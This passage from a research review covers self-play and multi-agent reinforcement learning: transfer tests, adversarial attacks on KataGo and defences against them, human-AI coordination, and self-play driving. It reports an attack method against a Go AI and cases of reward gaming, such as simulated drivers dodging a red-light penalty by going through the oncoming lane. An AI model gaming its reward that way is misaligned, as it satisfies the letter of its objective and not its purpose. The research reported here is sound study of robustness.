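The paper warns against reading these numbers as a ratio of learning speeds, because the 2019 agents began with random weights and had to learn even how objects move. The experiment also cannot show what reward training leaves out, because what the agents learned between rounds was stored in written notes. It does support the idea that the long delays in the original came from the difficulty of discovery. A random network almost never carries a ramp to a wall and climbs it, whereas a model trained on text about ramps can generate the idea and then only has to work out where to put the ramp. The strategy that training finds most easily therefore depends on what the agent had already learned, as well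 as on the game.

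## Whether the skills transfer to other tasks

By the last stage of training, the hiders in OpenAI's game had been building forts for more than 400 million games. If skills work only where they earned reward, these agents should be no better than an untrained network at building a shelter in another task. Baker and colleagues tested the agents on a shelter-building task and four others.

### Five tests for the hide-and-seek agents

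Each test involves a single agent, with the same controls and kinds of objects as hide-and-seek. The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with a fresh network and with agents first trained on a reward for novelty.

| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind walls, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty agents |
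| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as the fresh network, but slower to learn |

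In Object Counting, the researchers kept the agents' weights fixed and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory, so the test measures whether an agent already keeps track of objects it can no longer see. In the other four tasks, they fine-tuned the agents on each task.

The three gains were small, and each result is an average over three training runs, or six for Construction from Blueprint. Still, the gains count against the "only where rewarded" claim. Oddly, though, the agents gained nothing on Shelter Construction, the test closest to what the hiders had practised.

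Baker's team also tested copies of the agents from each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, performance improved with every stage, and agents from the last stage did about 20 per cent better than agents from the first. On Object Counting, agents from stage 1, which could only run and chase, did much better than all the baselines, but the later agents had lost the ability. Perhaps keeping track of hidden things helps in a plain chase, and later updates overwrote that skill.

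On the two building tests, stage 1 agents, which had not yet built forts, did about as well as agents that had learned to build forts and lock ramps. The gain on Construction from Blueprint therefore probably didn't come from fort building.

### Reused features and reused skills

Baker and colleagues distinguish between features and skills. A feature is something the network computes from its observations, such as how far away a box is. A skill is a way of acting on that information, such as fetching boxes and closing a gap with them. They conjecture that the three gains came from reusing features, and that a gain on the other two tests would have required reusing skills, which is much harder. They think the network stores its skills in a tangled form that fine-tuning can't easily separate.

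The stage comparison fits this conjecture, but the agents may also have had a building skill that the test did not reveal. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the last layer of each network with random weights. This layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for each action, so even an agent that was expert at building would have started the test by moving more or less at random.

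The test also removed the circumstances in which hiders build. There were no seekers, and the input for remaining preparation time was always zero. In hide-and-seek, zero means that the seekers are already free to move and the time for building is over. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could keep the last layer and let the preparation time count down. If the agents then promptly walled in the cylinder, that would show they already had the skill.

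The fresh network was also hard to beat because the tests helped it learn. In Shelter Construction, 100 rays point at the cylinder from the edges of the room, and the agent loses a little reward for each ray that reaches it. Even one well-placed box improves the score, so a network can learn the task step by step without knowing anything about shelters.

Baker's team also ran the agents, with fixed weights, in versions of hide-and-seek with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. The agents had trained with one to three hiders, two ramps and up to nine boxes. With four to six hiders, or three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, even though every extra hider has to stay out of sight and every extra ramp has to be secured. Extra boxes made even less difference. The agents had evidently learned something more general than a routine for particular arenas, but the game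 and its reward had not changed.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether the goal of such work is to train agents "for one particular niche" or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to handle situations they have never experienced. The hide-and-seek agents look more like specialists. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, told the magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but they might not organise knowledge as humans do.

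### What a hider needs to know

If features are what carries over, it matters which ones an agent learns. *Visual hide and seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simpler game, where a hider sees the world through a simulated camera and tries not to be caught. Only the hider learns, while the seeker follows a fixed program that heads for the hider when it is in view and otherwise searches. The hider's basic reward is 0.001 for each step it survives and −1 for being caught.

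After training, the researchers tested whether the activity of the network's middle layers revealed if the seeker could currently see the hider. They did this by fitting a simple classifier to that activity, and did the same with untrained networks for comparison.

| Version of the game | Average steps survived (of 1,000) | Visibility read correctly, trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
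| Faster hider | 526 | 78% | 60% |
| Basic | 500 | 75% | 64% |
| Faster hider, extra reward for staying unseen | 406 | 63% | 60% |
| Seeker searches at random, random maps | 291 | 95% | 71% |
| Seeker searches at random | 277 | 95% | 65% |
| Extra reward for staying unseen | 236 | 95% | 66% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 81% | 69% |

Chen, Song and colleagues conclude that a moderate weakness is best for learning informative features, because the agent has to make up for it by understanding its surroundings. The hiders that survived longest did not have the most informative features, and neither did the slow hider, which was nearly always caught.

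The table supports a slightly different conclusion. Whether the hider has to keep watching the seeker seems to matter more than the hider's speed. Changing only the speed moved the figure between 75 and 81 per cent, and the three hiders at 95 per cent were no slower than the basic one. Two of those three faced a seeker that searched unpredictably. The third was rewarded directly for staying unseen, so it unsurprisingly learned when it was visible. Against a predictable seeker, the basic hider learned to turn its back and run, which takes little knowledge of who can see whom.

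This is what the minimum-skill claim would predict for features. The hiders learned most about their own visibility in the games where that knowledge was most useful, and a fast hider that could simply outrun the seeker learned hardly any more than an untrained network had by chance. (The classifier shows only that the information was present, and the hider may not have used it.)

### Training on many games

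The hide-and-seek agents trained on one game, so a general skill may have had no advantage over a narrow one. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained on about 700,000 games in XLand, a simulated world.

A program generates the landscapes, scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over them, and gives each of two or three players a goal. It builds the goals from simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. A goal can offer several options, each a list of relations that must hold at the same moment. The reward at each step is

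r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if relation j of option i holds in situation s and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. For example, an agent might earn 1 at every step in which it either holds a purple sphere beside a yellow one or sees its opponent. With about 200 relations and up to three options of three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals.

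An XLand agent receives its current goal as an input, and in a new game this input specifies what earns reward. This partly answers the objection by Vamplew and colleagues that an agent trained on one reward has no basis for adapting to another.

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn anything from. Before using a task, the training system had the agent and a player that moved at random try it ten times each. It kept the task only if the random player did badly and the agent reliably did better but rarely scored high.

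In the early rounds of training, the researchers also changed the reward so that an agent earned it for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which encouraged the agent to keep changing its surroundings. With both measures, new agents earned some reward in 84 per cent of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Agents trained without them learned nothing useful, so a wide range of games was evidently not enough by itself.

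The researchers kept the test worlds and test games out of training, along with 42 handwritten tasks, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned reward in every test task where that was possible. In hide-and-seek, it ran from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform. As a seeker, it stayed close behind the hider. Copies saved later in training were better at both roles, although no agent had trained on the game. But some training games had rewarded agents for seeing another player who had a different goal, so part of hide-and-seek was already familiar.

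One hand-written task put the target on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a setup the agent had never seen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the edge of the floor. It froze the slab with a gadget, walked up it and reached the target. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving objects around when it was stuck. Even such a habit would be useful in many unfamiliar games.

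The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, about half an hour of training. As a share of the highest conceivable reward, the average scores were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh network after the same 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, weights fixed | 39% |
| XLand agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

This gap is much larger than any in the hide-and-seek tests. The range of training games probably explains a lot of it, but the tests also differed. XLand gives no partial credit for getting closer to a goal, and the fresh network earned nothing on most of the tasks, so an agent that only knew how to walk around and pick things up would have had a large advantage.

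### Where the XLand agents failed

When the target lay across a chasm, the agent fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no places that could trap a player, so the agent had never needed to avoid them. It also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. In a third task, another player followed the agent, and the agent did not work out how to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent learned an easy version after half an hour of fine-tuning.

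The network's internal activity also suggests that the agent tracked little beyond what it needed. Stooke and colleagues could tell from this activity whether the agent was currently earning reward, although the agent never received the reward as an input. But they found no clear record of which relations held in the options the agent wasn't pursuing.

One habit is harder to reconcile with the claim that agents learn only the minimum skills their reward demands. The researchers let the agent choose between two spheres that were equally far from where it had to put them. Another player wanted one of the spheres. As training went on, the agent more often left that sphere alone, although this did not generally raise its reward in the task. Presumably, avoiding conflict had raised its reward in other games and the agent carried the habit over to this one.

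### Learning a new game while playing it

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out the rules as well. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that turn objects into other objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The game can hide these rules from the player, who then has to find them by experiment.

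AdA plays each game several times in a row. The objects go back to their starting places between attempts, but AdA keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement from one attempt to the next comes from what it remembers.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and 30 written by hand. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of the generated tasks. On the hand-written ones it improved about as fast as 19 human players did, although the humans played with some lag. It typically tried different combinations of objects until something worked, then repeated the solution faster.

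A second version trained partly on cooperative two-player games. On new tasks, pairs of agents learned to divide the work and to pass objects to each other over a wall. Neither behaviour was rewarded directly, though in some games sharing the work was the fastest way to earn the reward.

The researchers also compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on 25 billion. Agents from the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Larger networks also did better on new tasks overall. This is only weak evidence for the prediction that more capacity leaves room for surplus skills, because most of the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the skills that helped with them were useful in training too.

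AdA failed the Spacer Tool task, which requires using one object to move another, though humans could do it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and Bauer and colleagues think the task may be too different from anything AdA trained on. AdA still failed after a human expert demonstrated the solution, and it gained no new ability on any of the six tasks with human demonstrations. But AdA also failed Spacer Tool after fine-tuning on the hand-written tasks. The solution may just be hard for this agent to find or carry out, in which case the failure is weak evidence about transfer.

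### Learning from experts

Learning by watching others is a skill that would work in almost any game. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studies when agents acquire it. In the paper's game, an agent has to repeatedly visit three identical tiles on a grid in the right order, which it doesn't know. The first tile it visits always adds 1 to its reward. After that, each correct tile adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts 1.5.

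After the first tile, an agent that guesses has an even chance of being right, so it earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 on average for the next tile. Guessing increases its total reward only if it then remembers the order and keeps to it, which an untrained agent doesn't do. Agents trained alone stopped after the first tile. Ordinary agents trained alongside experts also stopped there in all five runs, although they could have watched the experts find the order.

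This follows from the policy gradient, because seeing somebody else succeed has no effect on an agent's weights unless its own reward changes too. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the agents an extra task, which was to predict what they would see next. The network had to minimise the average error

J = (1/T) Σ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

where sₜ₊₁ is the next view, ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction and T is the number of steps. An agent can't predict the next view well without predicting what the expert will do. Most agents with this extra task ended up scoring higher than the experts. They waited while an expert found the order and paid for its mistakes, and then they followed it. The remaining runs failed completely.

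Following experts also worked in new environments, with the agents' weights fixed. The environments were a game with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two, and two larger grids where walls hid a single goal. Each had its own experts. Agents that had learned to follow did far better there than agents trained alone or trained to imitate the original experts.

However, agents did not come to rely on the experts when wrong tiles carried no penalty, so the presence of experts was not enough to make agents learn to follow. Following could also displace other skills. One agent first learned to find the order by itself, but after about 500,000 games with experts always present, it was getting worse at playing alone and no longer explored without an expert to follow. The researchers then had a copy of this agent play alone in three quarters of its games. The copy kept both skills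 and played better alone than agents that had never seen an expert.

### Whether breadth refutes the claim

The XLand and AdA results refute the claim that agents learn skills "only where rewarded" if it means that a skill fails in any game that was not part of training. But training on many different games also changes which skills the reward requires. When each game brings a different goal, a routine that suits one goal earns little in the next, and an agent would need an enormous number of such routines. Reading the goal and searching for a way to reach it is probably easier to learn, and would then be the minimum skill the reward requires. The reward even more clearly required AdA to learn during a game, since training gave it up to six attempts at each task and it scored more if it learned from the early ones.

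How far this ability extends also depends on training. Agents trained with up to six attempts kept improving in tests until about the thirteenth, well beyond the situations that had earned reward, and then stopped. When Bauer and colleagues raised the training limit to 24 attempts and lengthened the agents' memory, the agents kept improving for much longer.

The agents' successes are mostly new combinations of familiar elements. The agent that climbed the slab had used ramps and frozen objects before, even if it had never made a ramp. It failed when it faced a chasm with no way out, which was a new element. This suggests a weaker version of the claim, that skills transfer to tasks that recombine what training required, but seldom to tasks that require something of a new kind.

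Recent results are compatible with the weaker version. *GROW* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent trained with reinforcement learning on some tasks and then tested on others as well.

| Kind of task | Success on tasks used in the training | Success on tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in the world | 35% → 90% | 41.9% → 59.2% |
| Using menus | 10% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% |
| Combat | 45% → 85% | 19.8% → 47.5% |

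The agents improved considerably on the tasks left out of training, though less than on the training tasks, and both sets of tasks were of the same three kinds. In *CrossEnv* (2026), language models trained to work with several software environments also improved on combinations of environments that never appeared together in training. Both studies started from pretrained models, so the models may have learned some of the transferred skills before they were trained with the reward.

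The weaker version is only useful if someone can say beforehand what counts as a new kind of demand. Otherwise its defenders could make it fit any result, by calling a demand a new combination when agents succeed and a new kind when they fail. Experimenters could test it by removing one element from a generator like XLand's, such as every task in which one object has to push another, and training agents on the rest. They would also need to train a second set of agents on all the tasks, to check that agents can learn to push at all. If the first set could push objects in tests without further training, the weaker version would be wrong as well.

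## Weaknesses that self-play leaves in strong players

A self-play agent can beat every opponent it has met and still lack a skill that most human players have. Its opponents were all versions of itself, so they probably lacked the skill too and could not exploit its absence. Self-play may never have required the skill, or it may have required it and the agent failed to learn it. To find out which, researchers can change the opponents or partners so that the skill clearly increases reward, and then train again. If the agent learns the skill, the earlier training probably didn't require it. If the agent still fails, at least part of the problem is how it learns.

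### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to beat the Go program KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker had no access to those weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it did this during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to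 win.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

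So they trained another attacker against the patched program, using 14 per cent of the computing power that went into training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

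The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. This makes a cycle, because KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make a cycle that includes a superhuman program unlikely.

People can also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the method against several more of the top Go programs.

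### A ring of stones

The second attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

In Go, stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. In this small example, it is White's turn:

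```
.  B  B  B  B  .  .  .
B  W  W  W  W  B  .  .
B  W  B  +  W  a  W  W
B  W  W  W  W  B  .  .
.  B  B  B  B  .  .  .
```

The ring of ten white stones has only two empty points next to it, marked + and a. If White plays at a, the ring joins the white stones on the right, which have plenty of empty points around them. If White plays elsewhere, Black takes a and only + is left. White can then play at + and capture the black stone inside, but Black plays where that stone was and captures all eleven white stones.

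A beginner can tell by counting when a ring of stones is in danger, but KataGo misjudges the danger even on large rings and plays elsewhere. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that KataGo's developer suspected the network had learned a local rule for judging a group's safety. Such a rule might, for example, pass a count of empty points from each stone to the next. In a chain with two ends, the count for each empty point reaches a given stone by one route. In a ring, it can arrive from both directions, so the rule could count the same point twice and overestimate how safe the group is.

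That is only an illustration, but Wang's team found signs that the closed ring itself matters. They compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. Activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th differed strongly.

Self-play may never have corrected the mistake because the same network plays both sides. If it overestimates the safety of a white ring, it also underestimates Black's chances of capturing it, so it seldom tries when it plays Black. A player that misjudges rings can still win half its games against a copy of itself. Counting how often rings decided KataGo's self-play games would test this explanation.

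### Three defences

After Wang's team published the attack, KataGo's developer began using ring positions to open some self-play games, at first about one in 1,250. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang's team then trained it further against the new KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo with this defence, along with two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender trained in turn for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

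| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in KataGo's self-play | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one attacker and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits to the original attacker | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

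All but one of the new attackers in the table captured rings. The exception, which won 91 per cent of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it recapturing. The defences still made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when the defender had 4,096 visits.

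The original weakness fits the explanation that self-play never demanded the skill. Once a small share of games began from ring positions, KataGo learned to defend against the attacker that had beaten it. But the nine-round defender met ring attacks in nearly a fifth of its games and still could not handle new kinds of ring. Humans find the differences between the rings subtle, and none of the rings much harder to defend. Tseng and colleagues say players can easily explain the defence to a novice, but the networks failed to learn what the rings have in common, even from many games that depended on it.

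This looks like a failure to learn, but it might also be that training never demanded a general rule. In each round the defender only had to beat the attackers it had met so far, and a fix for the rings those attackers used most earned as much reward as a general rule would have. Similarly, the agents in Kottur's signalling game gave each object a serial number that was useless for new objects. But the defender's training data covered all the earlier rounds, and at some point one rule ought to be easier to learn than nine separate fixes.

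Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training the network on thousands of randomly shaped rings and testing it on others it has never seen. If it can handle the new rings, the earlier training required too little of it. Tseng's team likewise thinks that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

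The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. But the transformer also learned by playing against itself, so its failure can't show whether the cause is self-play or something common to neural networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent has little incentive to explore when its only opponent reasons exactly as it does.

### Cooking with people

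A Go opponent has to find a weakness to exploit it, but a partner in a cooperative game can expose one by accident. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that earns 8 points with a perfect partner, but it gets only 1 when the human makes a mistake.

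The competitive half of this argument requires the agent to have worked out the worst case correctly, which KataGo had not done for rings.

Carroll's team tested the cooperative half in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, and both receive 20 points when they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Early in training, agents also got some reward for steps along the way. The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves and some in a population of agents. A third kind started in self-play and then gradually switched to a partner that had learned to imitate people from only about eight recorded human games in each kitchen.

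Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the imitation of human play scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, they scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). In some kitchens they also outscored pairs of humans.

The self-play agents learned habits that worked only with a partner who shared them. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. While a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for that person to deliver the soup from the top pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in one direction for a given task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

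This is strong evidence that self-play did not require the missing skill. When every partner uses the top pot, an agent gains nothing by learning to cope with a partner that uses the bottom one. The same learning algorithm, with the same reward for soup, produced agents that used both pots when they trained with a different partner.

The imitation might also have helped just because it behaved more randomly and led the agent into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since training in a population should have had a similar benefit but didn't help. However, their population consisted of similar networks trained on the same reward, so it may not have varied much.

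Later work suggests that the kind of variety matters. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045). *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a variety of skilled partners but still failed with a person who wanted to make tomato soup. It kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners made the highest-reward soup in different ways, but none preferred tomatoes.

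### Self-play on the road

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a very good simulated driver without any human driving data. This result may be surprising, because driving also requires cooperation with strangers. One network controlled every moving road user, up to 150 at a time, and gathered 1.6 billion kilometres of experience in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

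The reward had nine terms. Agents earned reward for reaching their goals, driving forward at a reasonable speed, and staying centred in their lane and aligned with it. They lost reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and running red lights. They also lost a little for each step they spent moving.

The researchers then tested the driver on three benchmarks without further training. All the scores are out of 100, but each benchmark measures something different.

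| Benchmark | Self-play driver | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 at most |

The CARLA result is a weaker test of transfer, because the training roads were stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA's own maps. The other two benchmarks use real roads that the driver had never seen. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged five of those collisions avoidable. But these scenarios only begin with recorded traffic, after which a simple program controls the other cars, so the scores are weak evidence of how human drivers would respond.

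The driver averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents when driving among careful copies of itself. Given the KataGo results, a record against copies is weak evidence of safety among unfamiliar drivers. None of the benchmarks includes an opponent trained to make this driver crash.

One likely reason self-play worked so much better here than in Overcooked is that the copies behaved differently from one another. At the start of each episode, every agent drew its own weights for most of the reward terms, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Agents couldn't observe one another's weights. Up to 5 per cent of agents sometimes couldn't see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply at random moments. Training therefore rewarded agents from the start for coping with unpredictable strangers.

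The reward also covered conventions such as staying in lane, whereas the Overcooked reward didn't depend on which way agents walked round the kitchen. Longer training helped too. In a test where several lanes merged into one, cars in the far lane usually failed after 5 billion training steps but got through reliably after 100 billion.

Varied traffic may matter more to a learning driver than copies of itself. *DriveZero* (2026) added up to ten copies of the learning driver to a mix of recorded and rule-based cars and found no consistent advantage over training one car in such a mix.

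### Rules of the road that self-play leaves out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained networks in much the same way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their drivers scored about 30 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for the 2025 driver. The networks were a tenth of the size and had at most 630 years of driving experience instead of 9,500, so scale may explain much of the gap. But some of the failures follow directly from the reward.

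The reward contained no penalty for ignoring stop signs, and the drivers often ignored them. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the driver had no other vehicle to deal with. They also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the result in only one encounter. The drivers had learned to avoid each other without learning the rule human drivers would use to decide who goes first.

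The reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light. In about 16 per cent of 110 red-light violations, the driver avoided the penalty by going round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reduced the drivers' reward to 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They then tested each driver among copies of itself and among replayed human drivers, who follow their recorded paths whatever the tested driver does.

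| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | Of which the driver's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play plus 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers first trained a network to imitate the human data, then penalised the self-play driver for departing from what that network would do. The self-play driver still learned to reach its goal safely through about 60 years of simulated experience, so the imitation network didn't have to be a good driver.

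Half an hour of examples cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, so the learner could evidently drive in a way that fits better with humans. Self-play had not required this, because copies that share an odd convention can still avoid each other. However, the drivers also left the road more often among replayed humans, in 1.4 per cent of scenarios compared with 0.6 per cent with self-play alone.

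## Language models trained with and against each other

Most of the agents described so far started from random weights, so any skill they showed came from training on a reward. A language model starts reward training after it has learned to predict an enormous amount of text. At that stage it is called a base model, and it can already explain the rules of poker, factor an equation or write a misleading advertisement, though often unreliably.

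A pretrained language model starts reward training with skills that the reward does not require. For example, a model given reward training only in poker can still translate French, which does not help it win. For language models, the minimum-skill claim is therefore worth testing only if it concerns what reward training adds or changes.

Reward training might create a new skill, or it might select an existing one by making the model use it more often. The policy gradient is well suited to selecting existing skills. In the box example, the push towards an action was proportional to p(1 − p), where p was how often the agent already took it. If a base model compares its options case by case in one game out of twenty, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, about a fifth of its maximum, so training can reinforce the habit from the first batch. A random network would almost never write out such a comparison.

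Selecting a skill and creating one differ in degree, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical difference is whether the model would produce the skill within the attempts that training allows.

### Small games and mathematics tests

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three text games, then tested them on mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Kuhn poker has only three cards (jack, queen and king). Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and can bet one more chip.

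One network plays both sides, and the prompt tells it which side it is on. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only at the end. Because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, Liu's team keeps a separate running average b of the returns R for each side of each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, A = R − b

A is the advantage used in the policy gradient, and α sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a draw gives the first an advantage of −0.3 and the second an advantage of +0.3.

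The table gives average percentage scores on eight tests. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 records of play by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
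| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. The model had never earned a reward on any of the test questions, which counts against the claim that skills work "only where rewarded".

Liu's team attributes the gains to habits of reasoning that are useful in both the games and mathematics. For example, a player who holds the jack and faces a bet can work out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one. According to GPT-4.1's labels, late in training the model went through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of mathematics solutions, where fewer problems call for it.

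Two facts suggest that training mostly selected these habits. The whole run used only 51,200 samples (400 steps of 128), whereas the hide-and-seek agents played 25 million games before they built forts. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already been through further training gained 2.0 and 1.4.

The game results also suggest that the base model was playing far below its ability. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a player that moved at random (24.5 per cent). Poor strategy can hardly explain that, and many of its replies probably contained no legal move. In Pig Dice, a game of deciding when to stop rolling, it won 0.2 per cent of games before training and 97.6 per cent after training on tic-tac-toe alone. The ordinary instruction-following version, which had not been through Liu's game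 training, also won 97.6 per cent. Tic-tac-toe can't have taught the model much about dice, so the training probably just taught it to answer in a usable form.

### Opponents that stand still, and models that stop reasoning

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Against a random player, training collapsed. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or Mistral Small 3, the models improved at first, then levelled off, and they gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play. This is what we would expect if a learning opponent keeps raising the skill needed to earn reward.

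The researchers think the models had learned to exploit their fixed opponents. They cite the win rate against Gemini, which rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while the self-play model's win rate stayed at 51 to 52 per cent against its version from 16 steps earlier. The test scores are better evidence, because a win rate also rises when a model really improves, and self-play keeps the rate near 50 per cent whether or not the model learns anything useful.

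Without the separate averages for each side, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until a typical reply was just the word "bet". The paper dates this change to within 100 training steps in one place and after 200 in another. Average scores on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent without the separate averages, but rose from 40 to 47 per cent with them.

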